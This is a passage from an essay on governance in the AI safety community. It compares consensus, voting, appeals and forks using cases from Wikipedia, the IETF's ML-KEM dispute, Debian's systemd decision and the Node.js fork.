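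Manifund's figures support the claim about Coefficient Giving. The other two claims rest on the author's experience inside and outside Constellation and on conversations with others, and nobody has measured them. One could start by checking whether people who have worked at Constellation receive new grants more often than equally experienced applicants who have not. That check would not show whether the network picks good researchers or merely familiar ones.

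One reader replied to the essay with a harder problem for its remedy, asking whether people who want to ban advanced AI and people who want to build it safely belong to one community, and whether they could ever want the same leaders. Another proposed sorting researchers into about five groups by opinion and giving each group seats in a small parliament. Each faction would keep its own representatives, but whoever drew the boundaries between groups would decide who had a majority. The factions would also need to agree on who could vote, as with Cremer's plan.

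### Power that outsiders distrust

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he made the argument, thinks AI safety people already gather more power than they realise. He calls the field "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever the motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students and try to keep some research secret. He thinks they do this more than most advocacy groups because they feel great urgency and care mainly about results.

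Outsiders can't easily tell good motives from bad ones, so they judge by who ends up with more power. Ngo argues that this is a sensible defence, and that it explains much of the hostility to billionaire funding and to withholding AI models from the public. He expects fights over control of AI to get worse as more people, including some who are better at winning them, realise what that control is worth. He recommends work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much control. He also warns people against seeing it as their own job to ensure that everything goes well, because anyone who believes that will soon want to control everybody else.

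If Ngo is right, a formal leadership for AI safety could provoke more distrust than a loose collection of organisations. But outsiders may treat a loose collection as a single bloc anyway. MacAskill thought effective altruism had the worst of both worlds because many people saw it as a single body, but it lacked a single body's tight coordination. One reader of Ngo's argument instead suggested that AI safety people should get at least somewhat better at winning power struggles. This might work for a particular law or appointment, but it would also confirm critics' suspicions.

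Ngo relies on general impressions to compare AI safety with other movements. Environmental groups also raise money, lobby and recruit students, and he gives no figures to show that they do this less than AI safety groups do.

In a 2026 LessWrong essay, Habryka worries about what happens to power after well-meaning people have gathered it, and warns, "Do not conquer what you cannot defend". In one of his stories, a scientist founds a promising field. Many researchers join, and some find they can publish flashy results on easier problems nearby. The founder dislikes conflict and doesn't think it is her job to stop them. Twenty years later the field is large and respectable, but the original problems are still unsolved.

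He fears that AI safety, effective altruism and LessWrong have gone the same way, and he sometimes considers quitting. Without them, he argues, people would still have worked on the problem, scattered across a "confusing patchwork of metaphorical city-states". They would have achieved less, but they would not all have failed together, and an ambitious or dishonest person would have had no single large prize to capture. He is equally doubtful about billionaires who hire staff to run a foundation and trust them to stick to its goals.

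His main example of capture is the AI companies. He estimates that more than half of the field's talent works at them, and he suspects that their commercial interests affect how hard researchers think alignment is. This is his impression, but the mechanism is plausible and could operate without orders from any donor or forum.

The best reply was that scattered groups are easier to capture. Spanish conquerors in the Americas and Persian kings in Greece both gained by setting their opponents against each other. An AI company could likewise hire from one small research group and fund another, and neither would be strong enough to object. On this view, the AI safety community needs formal membership and something like courts to defend what it has. Habryka partly sympathised but said he was burned out on trying. Another reader suggested an easier substitute for courts, a norm that anyone in an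 important position must debate people who seriously disagree with them.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Having many separate organisations limits the damage a corrupt leader can do, because he can ruin only his own. It offers much less protection against a pressure that acts on all of them at once, such as salaries at AI companies that no charity can match. Habryka's own Lightcone Commons has some protection against a corrupt leader, since fifteen evaluators share the decisions and Moskovitz made part of his money conditional on the first round going well. It plans to run a round every month, and there will be more to protect as researchers come to rely on it.

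## Whether consensus still works as a group grows

AI safety research is growing in several ways, and each strains consensus differently. More people work in the field, and new members may bring new objections. Funders have more grants to decide on, which takes more time from the people who read the arguments and rule on them, even if nobody new has joined. Mistakes could also do more harm as AI systems become more capable, which gives people a stronger reason to hold out against a decision they dislike.

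### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose everyone in a group writes one message and takes two minutes to read each of the others. Each member spends 18 minutes reading in a group of ten and 33 hours in a group of 1,000. Few people will read for 33 hours, so many members of a large group will give an opinion without having read the argument. The number of pairs who might fall out also grows, because a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for 1,000. That count overstates the problem on a forum, where people don't have to talk to each other two at a time.

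Unanimity gets much harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, the chance that nobody in a group of n people blocks it is 0.98ⁿ. That is 82 per cent for 10 people, 13 per cent for 100 and about one in 600 million for 1,000. For 100 people to agree as often as 10 do, each would have to block about a tenth as often.

Extra decisions can have the same effect as extra people. If a project needs ten people to agree on ten proposals, the chance that all ten proposals pass is also 13 per cent. If higher stakes raise each member's chance of blocking to 10 per cent, a group of ten will agree on a single proposal only 35 per cent of the time.

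People rarely object independently of one another. If one proposal in fifty has a flaw that everybody can see, and the members agree about everything else, the group will unanimously approve 98 per cent of proposals whether it has ten members or ten thousand. Growth makes unanimous approval hardest when members object for unrelated reasons, so it matters a great deal who joins.

On the social network X, volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the few people who wrote notes at first mostly agreed that the posts were misleading. After X opened the system to users around the world in early 2023, the share of cases with disagreement rose to 69 per cent. Raters have reached consensus on only 11.5 per cent of all notes. The new writers were both more numerous and more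 varied, so it is hard to tell whether their number or their variety contributed more to the disagreement. Unlike people at the IETF, writers also don't have to answer each other's objections.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which decision rule a sensible person would choose before knowing who would win under it. They weigh two costs against each other in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*.

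Requiring more people to agree to a decision reduces the harm each person expects from decisions made against their wishes, but increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Under unanimity the expected harm disappears, because anyone can block a decision. The effort rises very steeply near unanimity, because when a group needs everyone's consent, each member can demand most of the benefit in return for agreeing. If the group can do without any particular member, someone who asks for too much gets nothing, because the others turn to somebody else. The best rule minimizes the total of the expected harm and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

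Some towns let a landowner depart from the local zoning rules unless a fifth of the neighbouring owners protest. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that a stubborn neighbour has much less to gain from holding out under this rule than under unanimity, because he may not find enough others to join him.

The table uses invented numbers to show how growth affects the choice of rule. The first two columns of figures show how many hours of work a member can expect to lose each year. The last three show the total if a bad decision does five times as much harm, if agreement takes three times as much effort because more people have joined, and if both happen.

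| Who must agree | Being overruled | Deciding | Total | Higher stakes | More people | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one member | 100 | 1 | 101 | 501 | 103 | 503 |
| A quarter | 60 | 5 | 65 | 305 | 75 | 315 |
| A majority | 30 | 12 | 42 | 162 | 66 | 186 |
| Two-thirds | 18 | 20 | 38 | 110 | 78 | 150 |
| Nine-tenths | 5 | 50 | 55 | 75 | 155 | 175 |
| Everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 600 |

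At first the group does best with a two-thirds rule. If it only gains members, it should switch to a simple majority, and if only the stakes rise, it should require nine-tenths. If both happen, two-thirds is again the best rule, but each member now loses 150 hours instead of 38. Doubling the number of decisions would double each member's loss under any rule, so the group would keep the same one.

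Buchanan and Tullock expected that where people have very different values, decisions would be hard to reach and would risk serious harm to those who disagreed with them. They concluded that such a community should decide fewer things together.

Buchanan and Tullock treat argument mainly as bargaining, in which people know what they want and try to get the best deal. That fairly describes some disputes about grants. But when a researcher points out that a test measures the wrong thing, people who supported the test also benefit from learning this. Buchanan and Tullock leave out this benefit, so they make quick decision rules look better than they are for groups that are mostly trying to find out what is true.

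### Counting objections instead of people

Growth makes agreement much less difficult under rough consensus than under unanimity, because repeated objections count only once. Suppose 100 people raise five different objections to a proposal, and the group has a 90 per cent chance of answering each to the consensus caller's satisfaction. The proposal has a 59 per cent chance of passing, compared with 13 per cent when every member has a veto. If the group grows to 1,000 people and raises three more objections, the chance is still 43 per cent.

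Rough consensus requires a consensus caller to read the whole discussion and rule on it, which nobody has to do under unanimity. A large group that uses it transfers its members' vetoes to a few callers and can decide only as fast as those callers can read.

Wikipedia has the best records of how consensus works in a large group. When editors can't settle a dispute on an article's discussion page, one of them can open a request for comment by writing a neutral question. A bot advertises it and notifies a random selection of volunteers. After about 30 days, an editor who took no part, usually an experienced one, may close the discussion by stating the outcome. These closers do much the same job as an IETF chair, but nobody appoints them and they don't have to take any case.

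Under Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, a closer has to determine what the participants have decided rather than decide for them. Closers should weigh arguments by their strength and their fit with existing policy, and give some weight to how many people support each side. Editors call it a "supervote" when a closer puts a personal opinion above the participants' reasoning. In practice, closers differ on how much weight to give the numbers. One told researchers, "People say it's not a voting process. It kind of is."

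### Why a third of the discussions had no ending

Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues collected 7,316 requests for comment made on English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017, and interviewed ten people who often close them (Im 2018, *rfc.sql*, the dataset's page). *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang 2019) reports the full results. The researchers could establish how 7,087 of the discussions ended. Closers formally closed 58 per cent of these. Someone deliberately ended another 9 per cent without a formal statement, for example because everyone agreed or the person who asked the question withdrew it. The remaining 33 per cent went stale, meaning that people stopped commenting and a bot eventually took the notice down.

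Most of these groups were small. The average discussion had 12 participants, as many as the researchers with the dataset of prompts, and 34 comments. Wikipedia's failures are therefore mostly failures of small groups inside a very large community. (The biggest discussion drew 831 people and 2,375 comments.)

Consensus probably failed less than a third of the time. The researchers read 40 discussions that nobody had closed. In four, the participants plainly agreed and seem to have thought a closing statement unnecessary. In 14 others, participants complained that the person who started the discussion had, for example, asked a vague question, worded it unfairly or recruited sympathisers. In four more, they complained about bickering. The other 18 contained no explanation, though some were on subjects that few outsiders seemed to care about.

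In interviews, six of the ten closers also said it was hard to close a discussion on a subject they didn't know, and six said some discussions were too complicated to make sense of. Three left the angriest disputes to editors with more authority. A difficult closure could take several hours and make enemies. One closer had ruled on a fight between two factions, and opponents brought up the ruling when the closer later applied for a role on the site.

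The researchers also looked for features that predicted whether a discussion would go stale. Discussions with more participants were slightly more likely to reach an ending, while those with more comments and longer chains of replies were less likely to. This suggests that a few people arguing at length are a bigger obstacle than a crowd. It does not show that inviting more people would help, because an important subject may attract both participants and people willing to close the discussion. The best model was only moderately accurate, predicting correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for guessing that every discussion would reach an ending.

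Nearly 15,000 people took part in the Wikipedia discussions, but only 759 ever closed one, and more than half of those did it only once. The busiest closed 352. Discussions that someone did close took 46 days on average, including 17 days of waiting after the last comment. Zhang told MIT News that the shortage of closers was worst for long and consequential disputes (*Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*).

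Closing a discussion on Wikipedia doesn't always settle it. Two editors keep a list of challenges to closures, which has 80 entries up to mid-2017. Reviewers upheld 40 per cent of those closures, and 25 per cent were changed or withdrawn. The listed challenges concern only about 1 per cent of discussions, but two volunteers may well have missed some. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's own newspaper, recorded 50 signed comments in five days on a July 2025 challenge to the closure of a discussion about the article on Zionism.

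English Wikipedia got about 86 new requests a month throughout the study, and the number of active closers was rising. The figures therefore show how a very large community handles a steady flow of requests, but not what happens when requests grow faster than the number of closers.

### Seventeen decisions a day

*Who Decides What Stays and Why?* (Gao and Ji, 2026) examines all 47,030 discussions about deleting articles on Chinese Wikipedia between 2020 and 2024. More than a thousand people took part every year. But in 2023 one administrator, known as Shizhao, made 89.9 per cent of the decisions, about 17 a day, not counting cases put off for further discussion.

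Disagreement in large groups can't have caused this, since the typical discussion had only two participants. The number of people taking part even fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2024. Very few people were willing to make the thousands of small decisions required. Administrators also began postponing far more cases, from under 5 per cent to almost half, and nearly all of the postponed entries contained no new discussion.

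When so few people decide, their individual habits affect the outcomes. Closers overruled the majority in 4 to 13 per cent of cases with at least two votes, depending on the year. The two busiest administrators did so about equally often, but in opposite directions. When overruling voters, Shizhao chose deletion twice as often as keeping, while Manchiu chose keeping four times as often as deletion. They may have picked different kinds of cases, and Gao and Ji could not read the deleted articles to judge who was right. A quarter of the deletions had no stated reason, so the losing side often had nothing specific to challenge.

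Recruitment seems to be the main difficulty elsewhere too. Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026), in *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, studied administrators on 284 language editions of Wikipedia since 2018. Over half of the editions gained administrators, but almost two-thirds of the highly active editions lost them. This was mostly because too few people took up the work, as administrators were not leaving unusually fast.

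AI safety's funders could easily pay people to do this job, which volunteers do on Wikipedia. That would help with routine decisions, but less with contentious ones, because a small field has few neutral experts.

Software can reduce how much a closer has to read. Zhang helped build Wikum, which lets people summarise a discussion piece by piece, and tested it with eight frequent Wikipedia closers. With Wikum, they found it easier to spread the work over several sittings, especially when the discussion was open-ended. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that people cannot manage written discussions among tens of thousands of participants by hand, so algorithms have to do it. Today's AI models can summarise thousands of comments in minutes. But a summary can leave out an awkward objection or merge it with a weaker one, so whoever sets up the software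 takes over some of the closer's power. Participants would need a way to check that the summary kept their objections intact.

### Who gains power

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that large membership organisations end up under the control of a few leaders, whose interests drift away from those of the members. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested it on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, where anyone could open an account and edit. They used every edit from 2004 to April 2010 and measured three things:

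- **New administrators.** The odds that a wiki would appoint another administrator fell by about a fifth with each unit of growth in its contributors, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Administrative work.** When the number of accounts rose by 1 per cent, administrators made about 3 per cent more administrative edits, after allowing for the total amount of such work.
- **Reversed edits.** The same 1 per cent rise went with about 5 per cent more cases of administrators undoing the work of experienced contributors, after allowing for how much those contributors wrote.

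On average, a small group of original members kept the formal positions and used them more as their wiki grew. This happened even though many of the wikis had little formal structure, which fits Jo Freeman's argument about leaderless groups.

The measure of reversed edits is the hardest to interpret, because administrators may have been protecting their own power or keeping up standards as more people arrived. Shaw and Hill did not measure whether the wikis got worse. They also found that some wikis stayed more democratic than others, so the "law" looks more like a strong tendency, but they could not explain the differences.

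Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, studied amateur-run servers for the video game Minecraft, which are open to anyone and begin under a single head. The person who sets up a server makes all the rules, many by installing small programs that ban troublemakers, protect property or limit what players can do. Frey and Sumner contacted about 370,000 servers over two years and kept the 5,216 that lasted at least a month and reported enough information. They measured a server's success by how many players came back every week for at least four weeks, relative to the size its owner was aiming for.

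Owners of larger servers installed more rules, and more rules went with greater success on large servers but not on small ones. Owners of larger servers also relied more on rules that strengthened their own powers, but those rules had no significant link to success on servers of any size. Frey and Sumner nevertheless suggest that communities benefit from a strong administrator, partly because players are free to choose another server. Their results don't establish that benefit.

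These were also mostly tiny communities. The median owner wanted room for six players, and the median server had one regular. None of the communities started with consensus, so the study can't show whether it would have worked. Players can easily leave a server they dislike, but an AI safety researcher who falls out with the largest funder has far fewer alternatives.

### Dividing the work

Large communities usually split the work among small groups with narrow remits, as the IETF does with its working groups and Linux does with its maintainers. If 1,000 people form 100 groups of ten, and each group sends one person to a council, there are 4,500 pairs of people within the groups and 4,950 on the council, together less than 2 per cent of the pairs in the undivided community. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a decision, a group of ten can decide unanimously 82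 per cent of the time.

The council, however, has 100 members, so it would agree unanimously only 13 per cent of the time. It needs a different decision rule or a smaller council above it. And if a decision needs the consent of everyone in every group, all 1,000 people have a veto again. Splitting into groups therefore helps only as long as most decisions can be made within one group.

Buchanan and Tullock propose that a community should enlarge the group that decides for as long as the harm to the people left out exceeds the extra time and effort of including them. They add that people need less protection when they can easily leave a group that treats them badly and join another.

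Division also works only if the groups stay small. Mastodon is a social network made up of separately run servers, each with its own rules. According to *Federating Governance* (2026), written rules on the larger servers are more formal, much as they are in larger communities on centralised sites such as Reddit. Splitting up the network changed who makes the rules, but a server that attracts many users still has the problems of a large community. (The comparison is of written rules, so it doesn't show how well people on each server agree.)

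Some disputes in AI safety don't require the group to agree, because each side can act on its own view. Two teams can test rival ways of detecting deception in AI models and publish both sets of results, and if one team is wrong, the other loses little. Most grant decisions can also be split among people who disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, lets separate recommenders back projects that others would reject.

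A standard for inspecting AI models is harder to divide between groups. One group could decide what access inspectors get, and another could design the tests. But suppose the access group promises companies two weeks' notice, while the test group finds that a company can use the notice to prepare its model. The standard then fails even though each group did its own job sensibly. Somebody has to review the whole standard and send part of it back for revision. The IETF has a steering group for this, but AI safety researchers have no equivalent.

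The twelve researchers with the dataset were already a small group with a narrow remit. But releasing it would affect every company whose models the prompts can break, and other researchers who want to use the prompts to test models. By Buchanan and Tullock's criterion, at least some of those people should have a say. Adding them to the group would protect them from a careless release, but it would also bring in companies with a commercial reason to keep embarrassing results private.

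Splitting into separate groups works worst for the dispute over whether researchers should help AI companies make advanced models safer or try to stop them from building such models at all. Each side can form its own organisations and reach consensus within them. But the researchers who want to stop the companies can't get what they want that way, because the companies can keep hiring from the other side.

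## What communities do when agreement fails

When a group needs one answer that everyone must accept but can't agree on one, it has to decide some other way. The table lists the usual fallbacks, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Fallback | Who gains power | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revise the proposal | Objectors, and whoever writes the new version | Time, and sometimes the part that supporters wanted most |
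| Defer the decision | Anyone who prefers things as they are | Everyone else has to wait |
| Let a chair rule | The chair | The losers have to trust one person's judgement |
| Appeal | Whoever hears the appeal | Months of work, often for volunteers |
| Vote | The larger side, and whoever writes the ballot | Nobody has to answer the minority |
| Casting vote | The chair, who in effect votes twice | Half the voters lose to one person |
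| Fork | The people who do most of the work | Two teams do the same job, and users have to choose |
| Leave | The people who stay | The group loses critics, and often good workers |

Drastic options can affect a dispute even if nobody uses them. A chair who knows that half the developers could copy the project and carry on without her has a good reason to revise a disputed proposal.

### The IETF's appeals chain

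RFC 2026, the IETF's rulebook from 1996, sets out how to challenge a decision. Someone who thinks a working group chair has wrongly declared consensus must first raise it with the chair. If that fails, they can go to the area director who supervises the group, who "shall attempt to resolve the dispute" (quoted in Bernstein, 2025). They can then appeal to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors, and after that to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee. Each decision can be appealed within two months. Anyone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair can then appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF.

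An appeal can challenge the technical choice as well as the procedure, and Resnick thinks a technical error is always a valid ground for one. In appeals about procedure, the IAB can't make a decision that belongs to the IESG. Its ruling is final only on whether people followed the rules, as the IAB (2003) explained in an earlier dispute about internet addresses.

### One lock or two

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Before two computers can exchange encrypted data, they have to agree on a secret key, and a large enough quantum computer could break the traditional method of doing this. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in August 2024, is a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. Many systems now use a hybrid of the two, so an attacker has to break both. The cryptographer Deirdre Connolly wrote a specification for using ML-KEM alone.

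On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt her draft, which would make it an official project but not yet a finished document. Two weeks later they declared consensus to adopt it. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the older half of the most common hybrid, complained the same day.

Opponents argued that keeping the older method alongside ML-KEM adds almost no overhead and would still protect people if somebody found a flaw in ML-KEM. They also thought outsiders would take an official IETF document as a recommendation. Supporters wanted a standard for the many organisations that follow NIST's rules, and some argued that one method is simpler than two. If quantum computers do break the older method, keeping it will eventually be of little use.

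Bernstein took his complaint to the two area directors for security on 5 June. One of them, Paul Wouters, refused to process it. People who send documents to the IETF have to let it copy and modify them, and Bernstein had written that he did not consent to this. His email filter could also ask senders to agree to a possible payment of $250. According to the IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the missing consent was a valid reason to refuse a complaint, but the filter was not. The IESG also rejected Bernstein's argument that officials had to discuss his appeal entirely in public, because they only had to publish the decision and the reasons for it. It denied the appeal on 1 October without saying whether the working group had reached consensus, and gave him two weeks to resubmit his complaint to the area directors.

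Bernstein appealed to the IESG again. On 31 October the IESG (2025) asked Wouters to answer the question about consensus. Wouters had not taken part in handling either appeal, because Bernstein was complaining about him. He had also replied to Bernstein's original complaint in April with his own view of the arguments. So the first person above the chairs to rule on their decision, more than six months after they made it, had already taken a position.

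In his ruling (IETF, 2025), Wouters counted 23 participants in favour, including Connolly, and six against, including Rich Salz, who is now revising the IETF's rules for working groups. One other participant preferred not to adopt the draft but could accept it. Wouters upheld the chairs' decision. He went through the objections and explained why he found each too weak, but he ended by attributing the case against publication largely to "personal opinions of risk and trust". Nobody can test whether ML-KEM has an undiscovered flaw, so the other side was also relying on an opinion about risk, and the objectors had to persuade someone who did not share theirs.

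### Three last calls

While the appeals went on, the working group kept revising the draft. Before a group publishes a document, its chairs hold a last call to find out whether people think it is ready. Writing for the chairs in *WG Last Call*, Salowey (2025) announced the result of the first one in December. The largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft unchanged, a significant number wanted changes first, and a small but vocal number opposed publishing it at all. The chairs found no consensus and asked Connolly to add text on the reasons for preferring a hybrid.

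A second last call also failed. In June 2026, Salowey opened a third (*WG Last Call*, 2026), which asked only whether the group should publish or drop a specification for ML-KEM alone. He gave several reasons for asking again. The group had separately agreed to mark the hybrid as recommended in the public registry of encryption options and to give ML-KEM alone no recommendation. It had also banned a risky way of reusing keys, and outside standards bodies had written in to support publication. He asked people to state their position without further discussion, because most of the arguments had come up several times, but they sent more than 200 messages.

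This was close to the sort of vote the IETF says it does not hold, and some people treated it as one. On 2 July, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) told readers of an outside cryptography mailing list that "the vote closes July 8" and listed arguments against the draft. The chairs therefore had good reason not to count every reply equally. On 19 July they declared rough consensus. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with proven expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had arrived at this, and Salowey replied that the chairs would not release more detail. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but objects to the secrecy about the count. If the chairs had explained why each objection failed instead of giving a count, as Resnick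 recommends, nobody would have needed to know whose support they had counted.

The IAB had denied another of Bernstein's appeals on 30 June, but noted that the area director's first account of the 2025 adoption call did not accurately describe the record. After people began citing this remark in the debate, the IAB clarified that it had not accused the area director of bad faith, overturned the finding of consensus, or decided that there was no consensus. Wouters (2026) quoted the clarification on the same mailing list.

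By October 2026 the IESG had approved the draft, and an editor still had to prepare it for publication as an informational document, not a formal standard. The registry entry for ML-KEM used alone will be marked "N". According to the official definition, included in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), this mark means that the IETF has not stated whether the method is suitable. It does not mean that the method is flawed, "only that no consensus exists". The IETF therefore reached rough consensus on publishing the method, but not on whether people should use it.

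The objectors got more from revision than from their appeals. No appeal overturned a finding of consensus, but the December ruling sent the draft back for changes, and the group eventually adopted an official preference for the hybrid. The objectors could not have stopped people from using ML-KEM alone, because companies had already put it into widely used software. The chairs gained the most power, since they decided when to ask again, how to word the question and whose answers to give weight to.

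Under the July 2026 version of the procedure that Nottingham and Resnick propose, a chair could adopt a draft without consensus, and nobody could appeal on the ground that consensus was missing. This would have spared the IETF much of the 2025 dispute. But a group is less likely to abandon a draft after working on it for a year, so opponents would lose their best chance to stop it early.

### Debian's tied committee

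Debian is a version of the Linux operating system built by about a thousand volunteer developers. Its written constitution lets a Technical Committee of up to eight members settle disputes that the developers can't settle themselves. In October 2013 a developer asked the committee to choose a new startup system, the program that runs first when a computer boots and starts everything else.

The main candidates were systemd, started by developers at the software company Red Hat, and Upstart, from Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. Supporters of systemd thought it was technically better. Critics complained that it took over so many other jobs that people would soon be unable to run ordinary software without it.

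In February 2014 four committee members preferred systemd and four preferred Upstart. Two of the Upstart supporters worked for Canonical. Debian's constitution gives the chair a casting vote in a tie. The chair, Bdale Garbee, had already voted for systemd as an ordinary member, and he used his casting vote to choose it. Within days Canonical's founder announced that Ubuntu, which is based on Debian, would switch to systemd too, so Garbee's second vote settled the question for two of the most popular versions of Linux.

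In some parliaments, a presiding officer breaking a tie votes by custom to leave things as they are, so that a change needs a real majority. That custom would have kept Debian's old startup system, which no committee member had ranked first. The committee instead softened the result by letting developers replace its decision on systemd by a simple majority, rather than the two-to-one majority they normally need to overrule it.

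### How Debian counts a ranked ballot

That autumn Ian Jackson, a committee member who had supported Upstart, asked the developers to vote on stopping software packages from requiring one specific startup system. Debian's developers rank the options on a ballot, and the count compares each option with every other. Suppose 100 developers choose between three policies: packages *may* depend on systemd, packages *should* work without it where practical, or packages *must* work without it.

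| Developers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | May | Should | Must |
| 35 | Must | Should | May |
| 25 | Should | May | Must |

"Should" beats "may" by 60 to 40, because the 35 people who want "must" prefer "should" to "may". It also beats "must" by 65 to 35, so it wins despite having the fewest first choices. If people could vote for only one option, "may" would win with 40 votes. "May" would also win if the organisers eliminated "should" for having the fewest first choices and passed its votes on to those voters' next choices.

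A Debian ballot also includes a default option, which in 2014 was "further discussion" and is now "none of the above". Any option that fails to beat the default drops out, so voters can reject everything on offer. Sometimes the comparisons form a cycle. If A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 58 to 42 and C beats A by 55 to 45, every option has lost to another. Debian then ignores the weakest victory, which is C's over A, and A wins.

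In November 2014, Debian's developers voted on a question about startup systems. The ballot had four proposals besides further discussion. The developers chose the one stating that the project did not need a resolution on the matter, which left it to Debian's ordinary procedures. Another developer had added this option under a rule that allowed it with the backing of five others. Without that rule, whoever called the vote would have had much more control over the result, because the most popular answer would not have been on the ballot.

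Nearly half of the developers voted, but the result came too late to prevent much of the damage. Three of the eight committee members resigned that month, including people from both sides. Joey Hess, one of Debian's best-known developers, left the project. Opponents of systemd announced a fork called Devuan, which released its first stable version in 2017 and still exists. Most users and developers stayed with Debian.

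The developers voted on startup systems again in December 2019, this time on seven proposals. They chose to keep systemd as the main system while supporting work on alternatives. Only one proposal favoured systemd more strongly. The developers had taken nearly six years after the casting vote to choose a policy themselves.

### The Node.js fork

Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser, and many companies use it on their servers. In 2014 the cloud computing company Joyent owned the name and employed the project's leader. Many of the other main contributors worked elsewhere. They complained that new versions took too long and that one company had too much control. Joyent set up an advisory board in October, but that did not satisfy them.

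In December 2014, Fedor Indutny and other leading contributors published io.js, a fork of Node.js. They released its first version in January 2015, when Node.js had not had a major release since March 2013. A technical committee governed the fork instead of a single head. It looked for consensus at its meetings, and the moderator asked for objections before closing a question. If members could not agree, any of them could ask for a vote. A majority had to approve holding the vote, and a simple majority then decided the question. No more than a third of the committee's members could work for the same employer.

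Within weeks, in February 2015, Joyent announced plans to hand Node.js over to an independent foundation. The io.js committee voted in May to join, and in September the two projects released a combined version, Node.js 4.0. The merged project kept the old name and largely adopted the fork's way of making decisions. The contributors had no power to vote Joyent out, but they gained control of the project in less than a year.

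The contributors who forked Node.js succeeded largely because so many of the people who did the work left together. Users could also switch easily, because the fork ran most existing Node.js programs and used the same public library of add-ons. A company could try it on one server and go back the next day. Contributors still had to copy fixes between the two versions, and companies had to guess which one would last. Power went mainly to the leading contributors, since ordinary users had no vote in the new arrangement either.

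A later fork of the same software had much less effect. In 2017 some contributors started Ayo.js after a dispute over how the leadership handled complaints about one of its members. They had the same legal right to copy the code, but too few developers joined them and the project faded. A fork gives leaders a reason to make concessions only if they expect to lose people they need.

### What AI safety researchers could fork

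AI safety researchers could easily copy much of what they share. LessWrong's software is open source, and the EA Forum already runs on a version of it. Authors can repost their own essays on a new site, and a group that disliked a published test for AI models could usually modify it and release the result.

Taking the readers would be much harder. The first company to install io.js got working software even if nobody else switched, whereas the first person to move to a new forum would have nobody to talk to. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 regular writers would prefer a rival site, as long as at least 200 others were there. All 300 would be better off if they moved together, but each has a reason to wait. They could avoid this problem by making private pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed, though they would need someone they trusted to keep the list.

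Money also affects who can join a fork. Most io.js developers had employers who kept paying them whether they worked on io.js or Node.js. Researchers at AI companies could similarly leave a forum without risking their salaries, but an independent researcher who lives on grants may depend on a funder that prefers the old institution. A fork of the AI safety community could therefore end up with too many company employees, even if independent researchers had the strongest complaints.

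Reputation is also hard to take to a new organisation. A new institute can call itself an AI safety organisation without anyone's permission, but it has no record of good work for applicants and governments to judge. The developers who forked Node.js had to start with an unfamiliar name, io.js, because Joyent owned the original. They could build a reputation quickly because users could test the software themselves, whereas it may take years to see whether a new institute's research is any good.

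Some people have founded rival organizations anyway. The most successful is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021. They could not take OpenAI's models or its name, but they had rare skills, and investors were willing to pay for new models. Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The same two men now pay for much of AI safety research, so even this break depended partly on people who were already powerful in the field. Anthropic gave dissatisfied researchers somewhere else to work, but OpenAI kept its leadership and the researchers gained no say in how it was run, unlike the developers who started io.js and gained a say in Node.js.

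LessWrong's history is better evidence that leaving can work. The site got new software and a new head only after many of its best writers had moved to their own blogs. But they left gradually over several years without agreeing on a replacement, and for most of that time the community had no central place for discussion. A head administrator who loses writers this slowly may not notice, or may blame something else.

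Rival institutes put even less pressure on a large funder. If a researcher stops applying to Coefficient Giving, the funder can give the money to someone else. Only a mass refusal of its grants would worry it, and few researchers could afford to join one.

A standard for inspecting AI models would be the easiest thing to fork, because it is only a text. If researchers published a strict version and a lenient one, a company looking for an easy inspection would use the lenient one, whatever the strict one required.

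## How elected councils have worked in open source projects

AI safety researchers can't easily recreate a forum's readership elsewhere or walk away from a large funder, so they may need a way to replace their leaders. Elections are supposed to let voters remove leaders who behave badly, which gives leaders a reason to behave well. Several open source projects have tried elections after falling out with a founder or an unelected core group. The elected council that runs the programming language Python has lasted nearly eight years. At NixOS, a version of Linux, most of the moderators and several members of the elected committee left within about a year.

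### Python after its founder

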